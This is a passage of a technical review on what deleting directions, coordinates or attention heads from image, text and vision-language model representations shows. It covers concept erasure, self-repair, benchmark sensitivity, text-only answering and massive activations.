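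The number of deleted directions is also not the number of copies. The theorem behind LEACE implies that one projection along the difference between the class averages would be enough to hide parity from linear probes. The iterative method needed 96 directions in the transformer because it uses the probes' weights to choose directions instead.

One seed of Mamba on Parity had the opposite result. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to 0.514, almost exactly chance, but didn't hurt the model's performance. This was the only case where the probe fell to chance and the model still solved the task. The result is especially odd because the deletion was at the last of the four layers, after which only a normalisation and a linear output layer should remain. A linear output layer can't use information that no linear probe can recover. The normalisation may have made the parity linearly readable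 again, as rescaling did for the red and blue birds after LEACE, but this explanation is untested. Jiang doesn't draw a conclusion about Mamba from this case because the results differ so much between seeds.

Complete erasure was harder in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On Parity, the relative drops averaged 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. But only four of the 16 runs on Parity and Dyck brought the probe down to chance, and the standard deviation of Pythia's drop across seeds was 0.35. Jiang had also trained every model on the property he then deleted, so the model had to represent it somehow. A VLM trained on captions does not have to represent, for instance, the shape of a bird's beak.

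The tests on pretrained models also show that deleting a direction can be harmless because the direction contains very little variance. Jiang's probes scale every coordinate to the same variance, so converting their weights back to the original scale puts extra weight on coordinates that barely vary. For Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction held no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%. Yet copying in another input's complete vector at the answer position, one layer earlier, recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two inputs' scores, so that vector was almost enough to determine the answer.

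### Removing half of a text embedding

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted coordinates without first choosing a property to remove. They tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. Deleting a random half of the coordinates usually lowered performance by less than 10%. The largest average loss was 12.7%, for the encoder Contriever on retrieval. By contrast, E5-Mistral, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, kept 90% of its performance without the last 90% of them.

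The researchers tested three possible explanations and rejected them all:

1. **Anisotropy**, meaning that the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. They trained two models further with a contrastive objective, which spread the embeddings out. Halved embeddings still did about as well relative to full ones.
2. **Dimensional collapse**, which they measured by the average correlation between coordinates. The correlation fell during the same training, again with no clear change in how well halved embeddings did.
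3. **Outlier coordinates**, meaning a few with extreme average values. Removing these had about the same effect as removing the same number of other coordinates in five of the six encoders. In E5-Mistral, removing its 32 outliers gave a slightly higher score than removing 32 others.

The test for dimensional collapse is weaker than the other two, because a low average correlation doesn't rule out collapse. If embeddings with 768 coordinates vary only within a randomly oriented subspace of 384 dimensions, half of the space is unused, but the typical correlation between two coordinates is only about 0.04.

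Takeshita and colleagues propose another explanation. They deleted one coordinate at a time and found that many deletions improved the average score. Random deletion would remove both these harmful coordinates, which they call "degrading dimensions", and helpful ones, so the effects would largely cancel.

However, the individual effects are tiny. For the encoder E5-large, deleting any one coordinate changed a classification score of about 0.714 by less than 0.001. Whether a coordinate counts as degrading also depends on the benchmark. For MPNet, 595 of 768 coordinates did on the retrieval benchmark but only 246 on the classification benchmark. Noise would also put coordinates with no real effect on both sides of zero. They needn't split evenly, since every deletion is scored on the same queries. If the right document is barely in second place for some query, almost any small change that alters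 the order will raise the score.

Agreement between datasets would be better evidence. No coordinate was degrading in all 13 retrieval datasets, and more than 20% of MPNet's were degrading in five. But chance could produce a similar share. If each coordinate had an independent 40% chance of being degrading in each dataset, 22% would be degrading in exactly five. Deleting only the degrading coordinates improved Sentence-T5's retrieval score, but the researchers appear to have chosen those coordinates using the same benchmark, which would inflate the improvement.

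They also compared random deletion with principal component analysis, keeping the half of the directions with the highest variance. This was better than random deletion in most cases, but on retrieval Contriever kept 87% of its performance after random deletion and only 77% after losing its low-variance directions. The researchers had estimated the variances on sentences from a different kind of dataset, so this is another case where low variance in the reference data was a poor guide to which directions a task needs.

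In language models, the effect of deletion varied greatly with the task. Deleting half of the final vector before the output layer lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 0.718 to 0.709. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, its score fell from 0.766 to below 0.05. A likely reason is that the model has to write out a long solution. If each token had a 95% chance of being unaffected by the deletion, a 100-token solution would be unaffected only 0.6% of the time.

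### Why a random half can be enough

A score can survive random deletion even if no coordinate is harmful and none has a copy. The score of an image $x$ and a caption $t$ is a sum, $s = \sum_i x_i t_i$. Keep each coordinate independently with probability $q$, and let $b_i$ be 1 if coordinate $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. Dividing by $q$ to make up for the missing terms gives

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i b_i\, x_i t_i$$

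The average of $\hat s$ over random draws is $s$. Each $b_i$ has variance $q(1-q)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{q(1-q)}{q^2}\sum_i x_i^2 t_i^2 = \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i x_i^2 t_i^2$$

The average squared coordinate of a random unit vector with $d$ coordinates is $1/d$, so for two independent vectors of this kind, the sum is about $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$. With $d = 512$ and $q = 0.5$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/512} \approx 0.044$. Removing only 21 coordinates gives $q = 491/512$ and a standard deviation of 0.009.

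Classification depends on the difference between two scores. The captions about the red and the blue bird scored 0.31 and 0.27 with the photograph. If the captions have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, so the error in the difference has 0.45 times the standard deviation of the error in a single score. Deleting half of the coordinates then adds a typical error of about 0.020 to the difference of 0.04, which reverses the decision in about 2% of draws. Deleting 21 coordinates adds a typical error of about 0.004, which almost never reverses it. Dividing by $q$ doesn't affect these decisions because it scales every caption's score equally.

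Deleting coordinates is like polling half of a sample, which gives nearly the same result as polling all of it. Each coordinate holds its own small part of the evidence, so losing some makes the total less precise. This is also consistent with E5-Mistral's high tolerance for deletion, since deleting 90% of its 4,096 coordinates gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9/4096} \approx 0.047$, almost the same as deleting half of 512.

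The argument fails if a few coordinates dominate. If one coordinate makes up 36% of the squared length of both vectors, it contributes $0.36^2$ to the sum, and the standard deviation at $q = 0.5$ is at least 0.36. Random deletion also does more harm when a task has many nearly tied options. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that, in image networks, many random subsets of a layer's neurons did about as well as the whole layer when reused for new tasks. The smallest subset that worked also depended on the task, as well as on how the network had been trained.

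Therefore, if removing random coordinates does little harm, this does not show that they were empty. The same formula would apply if every one of them contained relevant information.

### When later components compensate

In the examples so far, the surviving information was already present before the deletion. A deletion inside a network can also change what later components do, and researchers call it self-repair when those components compensate for the deletion. Suppose component A contributes 1 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component B adds whatever is needed to bring the score up to 1. Normally B adds nothing, but if an experimenter deletes A, B adds 1 and the score stays the same. Deleting only B has no effect either. The score falls to 0 only if both are deleted.

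The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Much of the signal for that name in the output comes from three attention heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting all three changes the score margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

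Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation, the same effect when deleted alone, and the same local influence on the output. Their method therefore deletes each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after deleting the three main heads, and ranks candidates by how much more effect the second deletion has. This distinguished the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the three main heads with other sets of three whose deletion did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

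Self-repair is widespread in language models but incomplete. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score lost by deleting attention layers in the middle of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair even for attention heads in the last layer, where no later attention layer can take over. Normalisation is part of the explanation, because it divides the final vector by its length. If deleting a head shortens that vector from 10 to 9, every other contribution becomes 11% larger.

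Some apparent repair may also occur because deleting a component stops a later one from counteracting it. Suppose a component contributes 1 to an answer, and a later one always subtracts 30% of whatever the first contributes, leaving a total of 0.7. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the total falls by 0.7 rather than 1, and the later component's contribution rises from −0.3 to 0. That rise looks like compensation, but the later component is still subtracting 30% of the first one's contribution, which is now 0. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 example to two heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict.

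Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to several values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later directions changed roughly linearly with the neurons' value, whereas a component that switches on only after a loss would have produced a bend. Of those 68 directions, 52 opposed the neurons' signal.

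Their analysis also shows that setting a component to zero may not remove its signal. If a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the false version, the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past the value for "false", so later components receive a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement would produce.

It is still uncertain whether opposition explains all repair, since Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied a single task and selected directions connected to words for truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 units of repair in the model's output scores. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and all other heads and layers supplied 0.51. The 0.51 could come from true backups or from components that had opposed the signal in less obvious ways.

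### Evidence from image encoders and VLMs

If deleting directions from CLIP's final embedding does no harm, self-repair can't be the reason, because the only later step is rescaling the embedding to length 1. Self-repair is a possible explanation only for deletions inside the encoder or a generative VLM.

The most direct evidence for an image encoder comes from Gandelsman and colleagues' study of CLIP's neurons. When they replaced the outputs of all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 with averages and let the later layers respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. Accuracy was lower, at 29.6%, when they replaced only the part of the neurons' effect that reaches the embedding through later attention heads and kept everything else as in the intact model. The smaller edit did more damage, which suggests that the later layers' response makes up for some of the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute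 the difference to self-repair, but they did not identify which components respond or whether those components are backups.

Other evidence is less direct. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) deleted heads that seemed to represent the input image and found that some deletions barely changed the output. The paper says this likely reflects self-repair, but those heads may have been unimportant.

In generative VLMs, removing a single attention head often has little effect. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a picture and blocked one head at a time from passing on image information. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied cases where a picture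 conflicts with what a model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, deleting a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, deleting any one of the heads alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%.

Neither result requires self-repair. Suppose an answer leads by 3 points and 21 heads contribute 0.2 points each. Deleting one head leaves a lead of 2.8, while deleting all of them turns it into a deficit of 1.2. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, single deletions reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

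In a second, more informative experiment, Kim and colleagues blocked many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model in which each head adds a fixed amount to the score. The linear model explained at least 77% of the variance on average in every VLM, so most of the effect is close to a simple sum. They then counted how many of the most important heads could restore 80% of the score by themselves, and how many they had to block to remove 80% of it. Removing 80% took many more heads than restoring it, and the difference grew with model size. If the effects were purely additive, the two numbers would be about the same, because blocking the heads that supply 80% of the score by themselves would also remove 80% of it.

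This is decent evidence that VLMs have redundancy among their heads, beyond a spread of small contributions. It doesn't show whether the extra heads were already doing the same work or only began to matter after the others were removed. Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by deleting the main heads and holding the suspected backups at their original outputs, and the margin between the two names dropped sharply. The same test would work in a VLM. If freezing the remaining heads made the damage much worse, the model would be compensating for the loss, whereas no difference would mean that those heads' contributions were already there.

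## What the chosen benchmark can register

Removing a direction can leave a benchmark score unchanged either because the information survives elsewhere or because the benchmark never depended on it. Zero-shot classification is the clearest case, since a short calculation shows how much of an image embedding has no effect on the result.

### Ten classes, nine directions

Suppose CLIP sorts photographs into ten classes, using text embeddings $t_1, \ldots, t_{10}$ in 768 dimensions. Whether class $j$ beats class $k$ for an image $x$ depends on the sign of

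$$x\cdot t_j - x\cdot t_k = x\cdot(t_j - t_k)$$

Every such difference is a combination of the nine vectors $t_2 - t_1, \ldots, t_{10} - t_1$, because $t_j - t_k = (t_j - t_1) - (t_k - t_1)$. These vectors span at most nine dimensions. A direction perpendicular to all nine adds the same amount to all ten scores, so deleting it from the image embeddings leaves the order of the classes unchanged for every image. There are at least $768 - 9 = 759$ mutually perpendicular directions like this, and an experimenter can delete them all at once without changing the order.

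The class vectors $t_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ and $t_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ differ only along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The image $x = (2, 1, 2)$ scores 2.2 for the first class and 2.0 for the second. Keeping only the part of $x$ along that direction leaves $(0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0)$, which scores 0.1 and −0.1, so the gap is still 0.2 even though two of the three dimensions have been removed.

In a real embedding, the 759 deleted directions could encode the background, the number of objects and the style of the photograph. Ten-class accuracy would not change, but a probe for any of these properties might fall to chance.

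ImageNet is a stricter test because its 1,000 class names provide up to 999 independent differences, enough to span all 768 dimensions. (SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 has 1,024 dimensions, so at least 25 still can't affect the order of the classes.) But deleting a direction along which the class texts barely differ rarely changes a prediction, as with the 164 low-variance directions of CLIP ViT-L/14. ImageNet's classes are also kinds of object. No two differ mainly in how many objects there are or where they are, so a direction for counting could be large and still barely affect ImageNet accuracy.

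The same edit can therefore look mild or severe depending on the dataset. *Prune Once* (2026) includes an example in which Wanda, a standard pruning method, sets 55% of the weights of a large CLIP model to zero. This damages the whole network instead of deleting chosen directions, so the nine-direction argument doesn't apply directly, but the losses still vary greatly:

| Test | Before | After | Loss |
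|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 97.04 | 96.12 | 0.92 |
| COCO, find the caption for an image | 68.56 | 66.30 | 2.26 |
| COCO, find the image for a caption | 52.28 | 48.62 | 3.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 87.50 | 79.92 | 7.58 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.45 | 69.50 | 8.95 |
| Flowers102 (102 classes) | 80.19 | 67.72 | 12.47 |

Accuracy drops more on Flowers102 than on ImageNet, even though Flowers102 has about a tenth as many classes, probably because telling similar flowers apart depends on small differences. An experimenter who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have reported a drop of less than one point.

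### Fifty images per class

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. A loss of 0.1 percentage points, which Grzywaczewski and colleagues reported for CLIP ViT-L/14, means 50 fewer images classified correctly. The average would fall by that much if a deletion took one class from perfect accuracy to zero and changed nothing else, so it doesn't show whether the loss is concentrated in one class or spread over a thousand. A reported loss of zero could still mean nearly 50 fewer correct classifications, because two accuracies that round to the same tenth of a point can differ by almost 0.1 points.

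Their figure is also a top-5 accuracy, which stays the same if a deletion moves the right class from first place to fifth. Top-1 accuracy can fall about twice as much as top-5. When Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned half the weights of an image classifier in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.81 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.39. At 90% pruning, the losses were 4.08 and 2.15 points.

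A more sensitive method is to compare the predictions before and after the deletion image by image. Suppose the model gets 50 fewer images right after the deletion. It might have lost 50 and gained none, or lost 1,050 and gained 1,000. A results table would show a drop of 0.1 points in both cases. If each changed image were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the net change would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of changed images, which is about 7 in the first case and 45 in the second. A net loss of 50 is therefore very strong evidence of damage in the first case but could easily be chance in the second. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples would miss the damage even in the first case, because at 75% accuracy their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

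A claim of "no loss" needs an equivalence test, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The experimenter decides in advance how large a loss would matter, then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. In the second case above, the interval runs from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 0.25, which rules out a loss of 0.5 points but not one of 0.2.

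ImageNet has too few images per class to detect small changes in a single class's accuracy. If six images in a class become misclassified and four become correctly classified, the interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 14. So even a careful experimenter can usually say only that average accuracy is nearly unchanged.

### Damage to particular classes

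Older work on image classifiers has found damage concentrated in a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single units from AlexNet, an early image network, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Because the classes are equally large, an overall drop of 0.2 points means that the changes across all 365 classes add up to a loss of about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them.

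Deleting another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in some class. The largest of 365 losses will be above zero by chance, but the classes with the largest losses also matched what the units responded to, which chance doesn't explain. An earlier study had found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much deleting it lowered overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this, but found that selectivity did predict the largest loss in any one class.

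Hooker and colleagues looked for the same effect after pruning weights. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each ImageNet class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. The difference was significant for 68 classes at 30% pruning, 170 at 50%, and 372 at 70%. At their 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so the 68 classes are weak evidence, but 170 and 372 are far more than chance would explain. The losses were more concentrated than the gains.

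They also counted the images for which the networks' most common prediction changed. Pruning 50% of the weights changed it for 2,193 images, while the net loss in accuracy corresponds to only about 405. Storing the weights in 16-bit format changed it for 2,019 images but lowered accuracy by just 0.03 points. Many of these images probably have nearly tied predictions that would differ between any two groups of networks. Human raters judged that 44% of the sampled images with changed predictions required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The raters also found the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the sampled images with changed predictions, so not every change is a new mistake.

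The evidence for VLMs is less systematic. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 kept much of its general ability after losing up to 45% of its parameters, while counting and the recognition of fine detail gradually got worse. In one example, the pruned model still counted three mangosteens correctly but called them purple onions. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy to score methods that delete image tokens. It defines the groups by background on datasets such as Waterbirds and by class on others, where the collapse of a single class would lower the score. The same measure would suit tests that delete directions, if each group has enough images.

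### Coarse and fine distinctions

The same loss of dimensions can also affect different tasks very differently. The most detailed comparisons come from text encoders. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first coordinates of each embedding. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on classification with two of its 3,584 coordinates, while E5-large, a smaller encoder, scored 75.69 with all 1,024 of its coordinates. But scores on retrieval, the task of finding the right document for a query, fell steadily as the researchers removed coordinates.

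In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) also stored each remaining number with fewer bits. The table shows how much of its original score gte-Qwen2 retains when they keep the highest-variance directions, rotate them at random, and choose the best combination of number of dimensions and bits per number.

| Storage, share of original | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
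|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 77.6% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 86.6% | 52.1% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 100.1% | 100.4% | 95.3% |

At the smallest size, each text has only eight bits, so there are at most 256 possible embeddings. That is enough to classify a review as positive or negative, but too few to pick one document out of thousands, because many documents must share the same embedding.

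The classification datasets are also easy because they have few labels. Four of the five have two labels, and the fifth has star ratings from one to five. By the same argument as for CLIP's ten classes, a linear classifier needs one direction for two labels and at most four for five labels. The researchers also trained a new classifier on the compressed embeddings, and it could adapt to what was left, while retrieval used a fixed cosine comparison. Part of the contrast between classification and retrieval may come from this retraining rather than from the task.

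The encoders also receive a different instruction for each task, which changes the embeddings. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with each instruction and estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of dimensions over which the embeddings spread. For gte-Qwen2, it was 22 with classification instructions, 32 to 36 with retrieval instructions, and 11 with clustering instructions. Clustering tolerates compression less well than classification despite its lower intrinsic dimension, so intrinsic dimension doesn't fully explain the order of the tasks.

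Retrieval isn't always the more sensitive test. In the CLIP example above, COCO retrieval lost less than ImageNet or Flowers102 classification. COCO has five correct captions for each image, and ranking any one of them first counts as a success. How fine a distinction a task requires is probably a better guide to its sensitivity than whether it is retrieval or classification. A deletion can even help one task and hurt another, as with IsoCLIP, which improved image-to-image search but made text-to-image search worse.

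For generative VLMs, the closest evidence comes from methods that shorten the sequence of image tokens. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025), shrinking the picture worked better on general benchmarks than elaborate methods for choosing which tokens to keep. At 99% compression, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 51.6% on MMBench with shrunken pictures and about 24% with two of the elaborate methods. Many of the questions evidently require only a blurry view of the picture. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) found that moderately compressed models kept most of their accuracy on POPE and MME but generally lost more on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture. Saini and colleagues used POPE, MME and MMBench to check their removal of text directions, and these benchmarks could therefore miss a loss of fine detail such as small print.

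### Questions that don't need the picture

Models can answer many visual questions without seeing the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 visual benchmarks. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. A model can sometimes get the answer from the question's wording or from general knowledge. The researchers discarded questions that the models answered correctly more than half of the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions, which removed 40.7% of the pool.

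The designers of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, nevertheless found that three leading models of the time answered 45–50% of it correctly without the images. Some of that is luck, since each question has four options. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

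$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy without image} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with image} - \text{chance}}$$

Applying the formula to the MMMU-Pro results, with chance at 25%, gives the last column:

| Model | With image | Without image | Simple ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
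| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Chance also inflates another of the study's figures. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 75% of MMMU-Pro. Three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58%.

Accuracy without the image also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Without such a warning, models often describe a picture they never received. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models responding this way draw on hidden patterns in the benchmarks. A researcher who uses only the guessing prompt may therefore underestimate how much of the score comes from text.

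For removal experiments, the consequence is that destroying all visual information lowers accuracy only to the level without the image. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the intact model, $A'$ its accuracy after the deletion, and $B$ its accuracy without the image. A more informative measure than the raw drop is the share of the image's contribution that the deletion removes:

$$\frac{A - A'}{A - B}$$

For Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro, $A - B$ is 18.4 points, so a drop of 3 points would be 16% of what the image contributes. The share can exceed 100%, because a distorted image may mislead the model more than a missing one.

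$A - B$ varies widely between benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared five models with and without images in ten domains. The gain from the image ranged from 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, to 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. For those models, an edit that completely erased the picture would lower scores on the medical questions by about one point, and a researcher could easily report it as harmless. The gain also depends on the model and the procedure. *Mirage* reported a gain of about 40 points for Gemini-3-Pro on the same medical benchmark, and the 1.2-point figure comes from an exploratory run in which a limit on output length cut off long answers.

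Questions that are too easy cause a similar problem. In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, 49.7% of the questions had an average accuracy above 90% across 12 models that were given the image. On MMMU-Pro, the best model had reached 90.64% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026). On easy questions, a deletion can reduce the right answer's lead over the other options without changing which one the model picks, so the log-probability of the right answer is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

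On better benchmarks, models score poorly without the image. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 tasks that require visual intuition, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% without the image. The use of open models matters because researchers can delete directions only in models whose internals they can access. With an older benchmark, an experimenter can keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, as Huang and Wang did with their flags.

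### Directions that might matter only under attack

All of these tests use ordinary inputs, and a component that is unnecessary for those could still matter for altered ones. Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks were more sensitive than intact ones to blur, noise and naturally misleading photographs. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, an adversarial attack (small changes to a picture meant to cause errors) lowered VLMs' accuracy by 5.4 points on average with all image tokens and by 9.6 with compressed ones.

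Those experiments removed weights or tokens, whereas Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied directions in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*. For a weight matrix $W$ inside the model, they took the input directions that $W$ shrinks most, which are those with the smallest singular values. An existing attack that does not use singular values moved the inputs of some MLP layers towards these bottom directions, but not the inputs of attention layers. They then designed an attack that deliberately pushes representations towards the bottom directions. On 100 ImageNet pictures, it changed the descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 more than six other attacks did. In Qwen2.5-VL, pushing towards the top directions did much less harm.

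This doesn't establish that the bottom directions contain anything the model needs under attack. The researchers measure alignment as a share of squared length, so a larger share in the bottom directions means a smaller share in the others. The attack could work by shifting the representation out of useful directions and into the bottom ones, which $W$ shrinks to almost nothing. In that case, the bottom directions could contain nothing the model needs.

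Deleting a bottom direction $v$ just before $W$ wouldn't settle the matter. If $W$ maps $v$ to $\sigma u$, where $u$ has length 1, the deletion changes the output by

$$Wx - W\big(x - (v\cdot x)\,v\big) = \sigma\,(v\cdot x)\,u$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, deleting a component of 5 makes a change of length 0.005, whether or not the picture is adversarial. Deleting the bottom directions before the preceding normalisation step would be more informative, because the remaining components would then regain the length that the bottom directions had taken up. If the descriptions recovered, the attack would have worked by crowding out the other components; otherwise, the damage would come from what it did to the remaining directions.

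## What a harmful or beneficial removal shows

A change in the score after a deletion can be misleading evidence of what a direction does, even if it seems more informative than no change. The deletion can do damage by producing vectors of a kind the model has never processed, and the score can rise because the experimenter deleted accurate information.

### Activations the model never produces

Suppose the component along a direction $v$ lies between 4 and 6 for every photograph, and a later unit outputs $\max(0,\ 3 - v\cdot x)$. The unit then outputs 0 for every photograph. Projecting out $v$ sets the component to 0, so the unit always outputs 3, and accuracy may collapse even if the differences between 4 and 6 carried no information. Replacing the component with its mean, 5, leaves the unit's output at 0.

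Inserting values from other inputs can also produce unfamiliar vectors, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the vectors of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. They also measured three common kinds of edit in language models (shifts along a mean difference, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and swaps of a learned subspace) and found that in each case the edited vectors differed from natural ones by more than natural vectors differ from each other.

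An edit can produce an unfamiliar vector without changing the output. This happens if the next weight matrix $W$ maps the unfamiliar part $u$ of the edited vector $h+u$ to zero, since then $W(h+u) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious if the edit activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate, or changes behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring.

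Superposition is another source of damage. Deleting one feature's direction from the pentagon of five features also shortened the other four. An experimenter who deletes a colour direction should therefore also test properties unrelated to colour. If accuracy on those properties falls as much, the drop in colour accuracy is poor evidence that the direction encodes colour in particular.

### Large values that work as constants

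*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in transformers are up to 100,000 times larger than others and stay largely constant whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at only two coordinates, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations act as bias terms that the model needs to function. LLaVA-1.5's language model derives from LLaMA 2, so it probably has similar activations.

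Deleting such a value can do damage through normalisation and through attention. Normalisation enlarges whatever remains. If a vector has one coordinate of 100 and the rest has length 10, deleting that coordinate makes the rest about ten times larger after normalisation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that later layers concentrate their attention on the tokens with massive activations, and that those tokens add nearly the same vector to every other token. Deleting the value could disturb this constant contribution throughout the text.

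Setting a coordinate to zero could make accuracy collapse even if the coordinate contained nothing about the picture or the question. Replacing its value with the mean is a good test, because this should have almost no effect if the value is nearly constant. However, the experimenter must compute the mean separately for each kind of token. If one token in a thousand has the value 1,000 and the others have 0, the overall mean is 1, and replacing the 1,000 with 1 would do nearly as much damage as replacing it with 0.

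Some coordinates with extreme values are dispensable. Deleting the 32 outlier coordinates of E5-Mistral's text embeddings slightly improved retrieval, though they were deleted at the end of the network, where no later layers depended on them.

Image encoders have a similar phenomenon, but its position varies between images. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found unusually long token vectors, mostly in uninformative background areas, which the network reuses for internal computation. They added extra tokens, called registers, to take over this role, and the long vectors disappeared from the image patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) splits this account into claims to test in other architectures, defining the outliers as the longest 2% of tokens. The claims include that outliers appear in models with more than 300 million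 parameters, and that they contain little local information but much about the whole image.

If this account is right, deleting the token for a patch of empty sky could harm a model's description of the bird below it, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses the sky to describe the bird. The long tokens can also distort the choice of directions. If 2% of tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they account for $2/2.98$, or 67%, of the total squared length. The first principal component of the image tokens may then mainly separate these outliers from ordinary patches.

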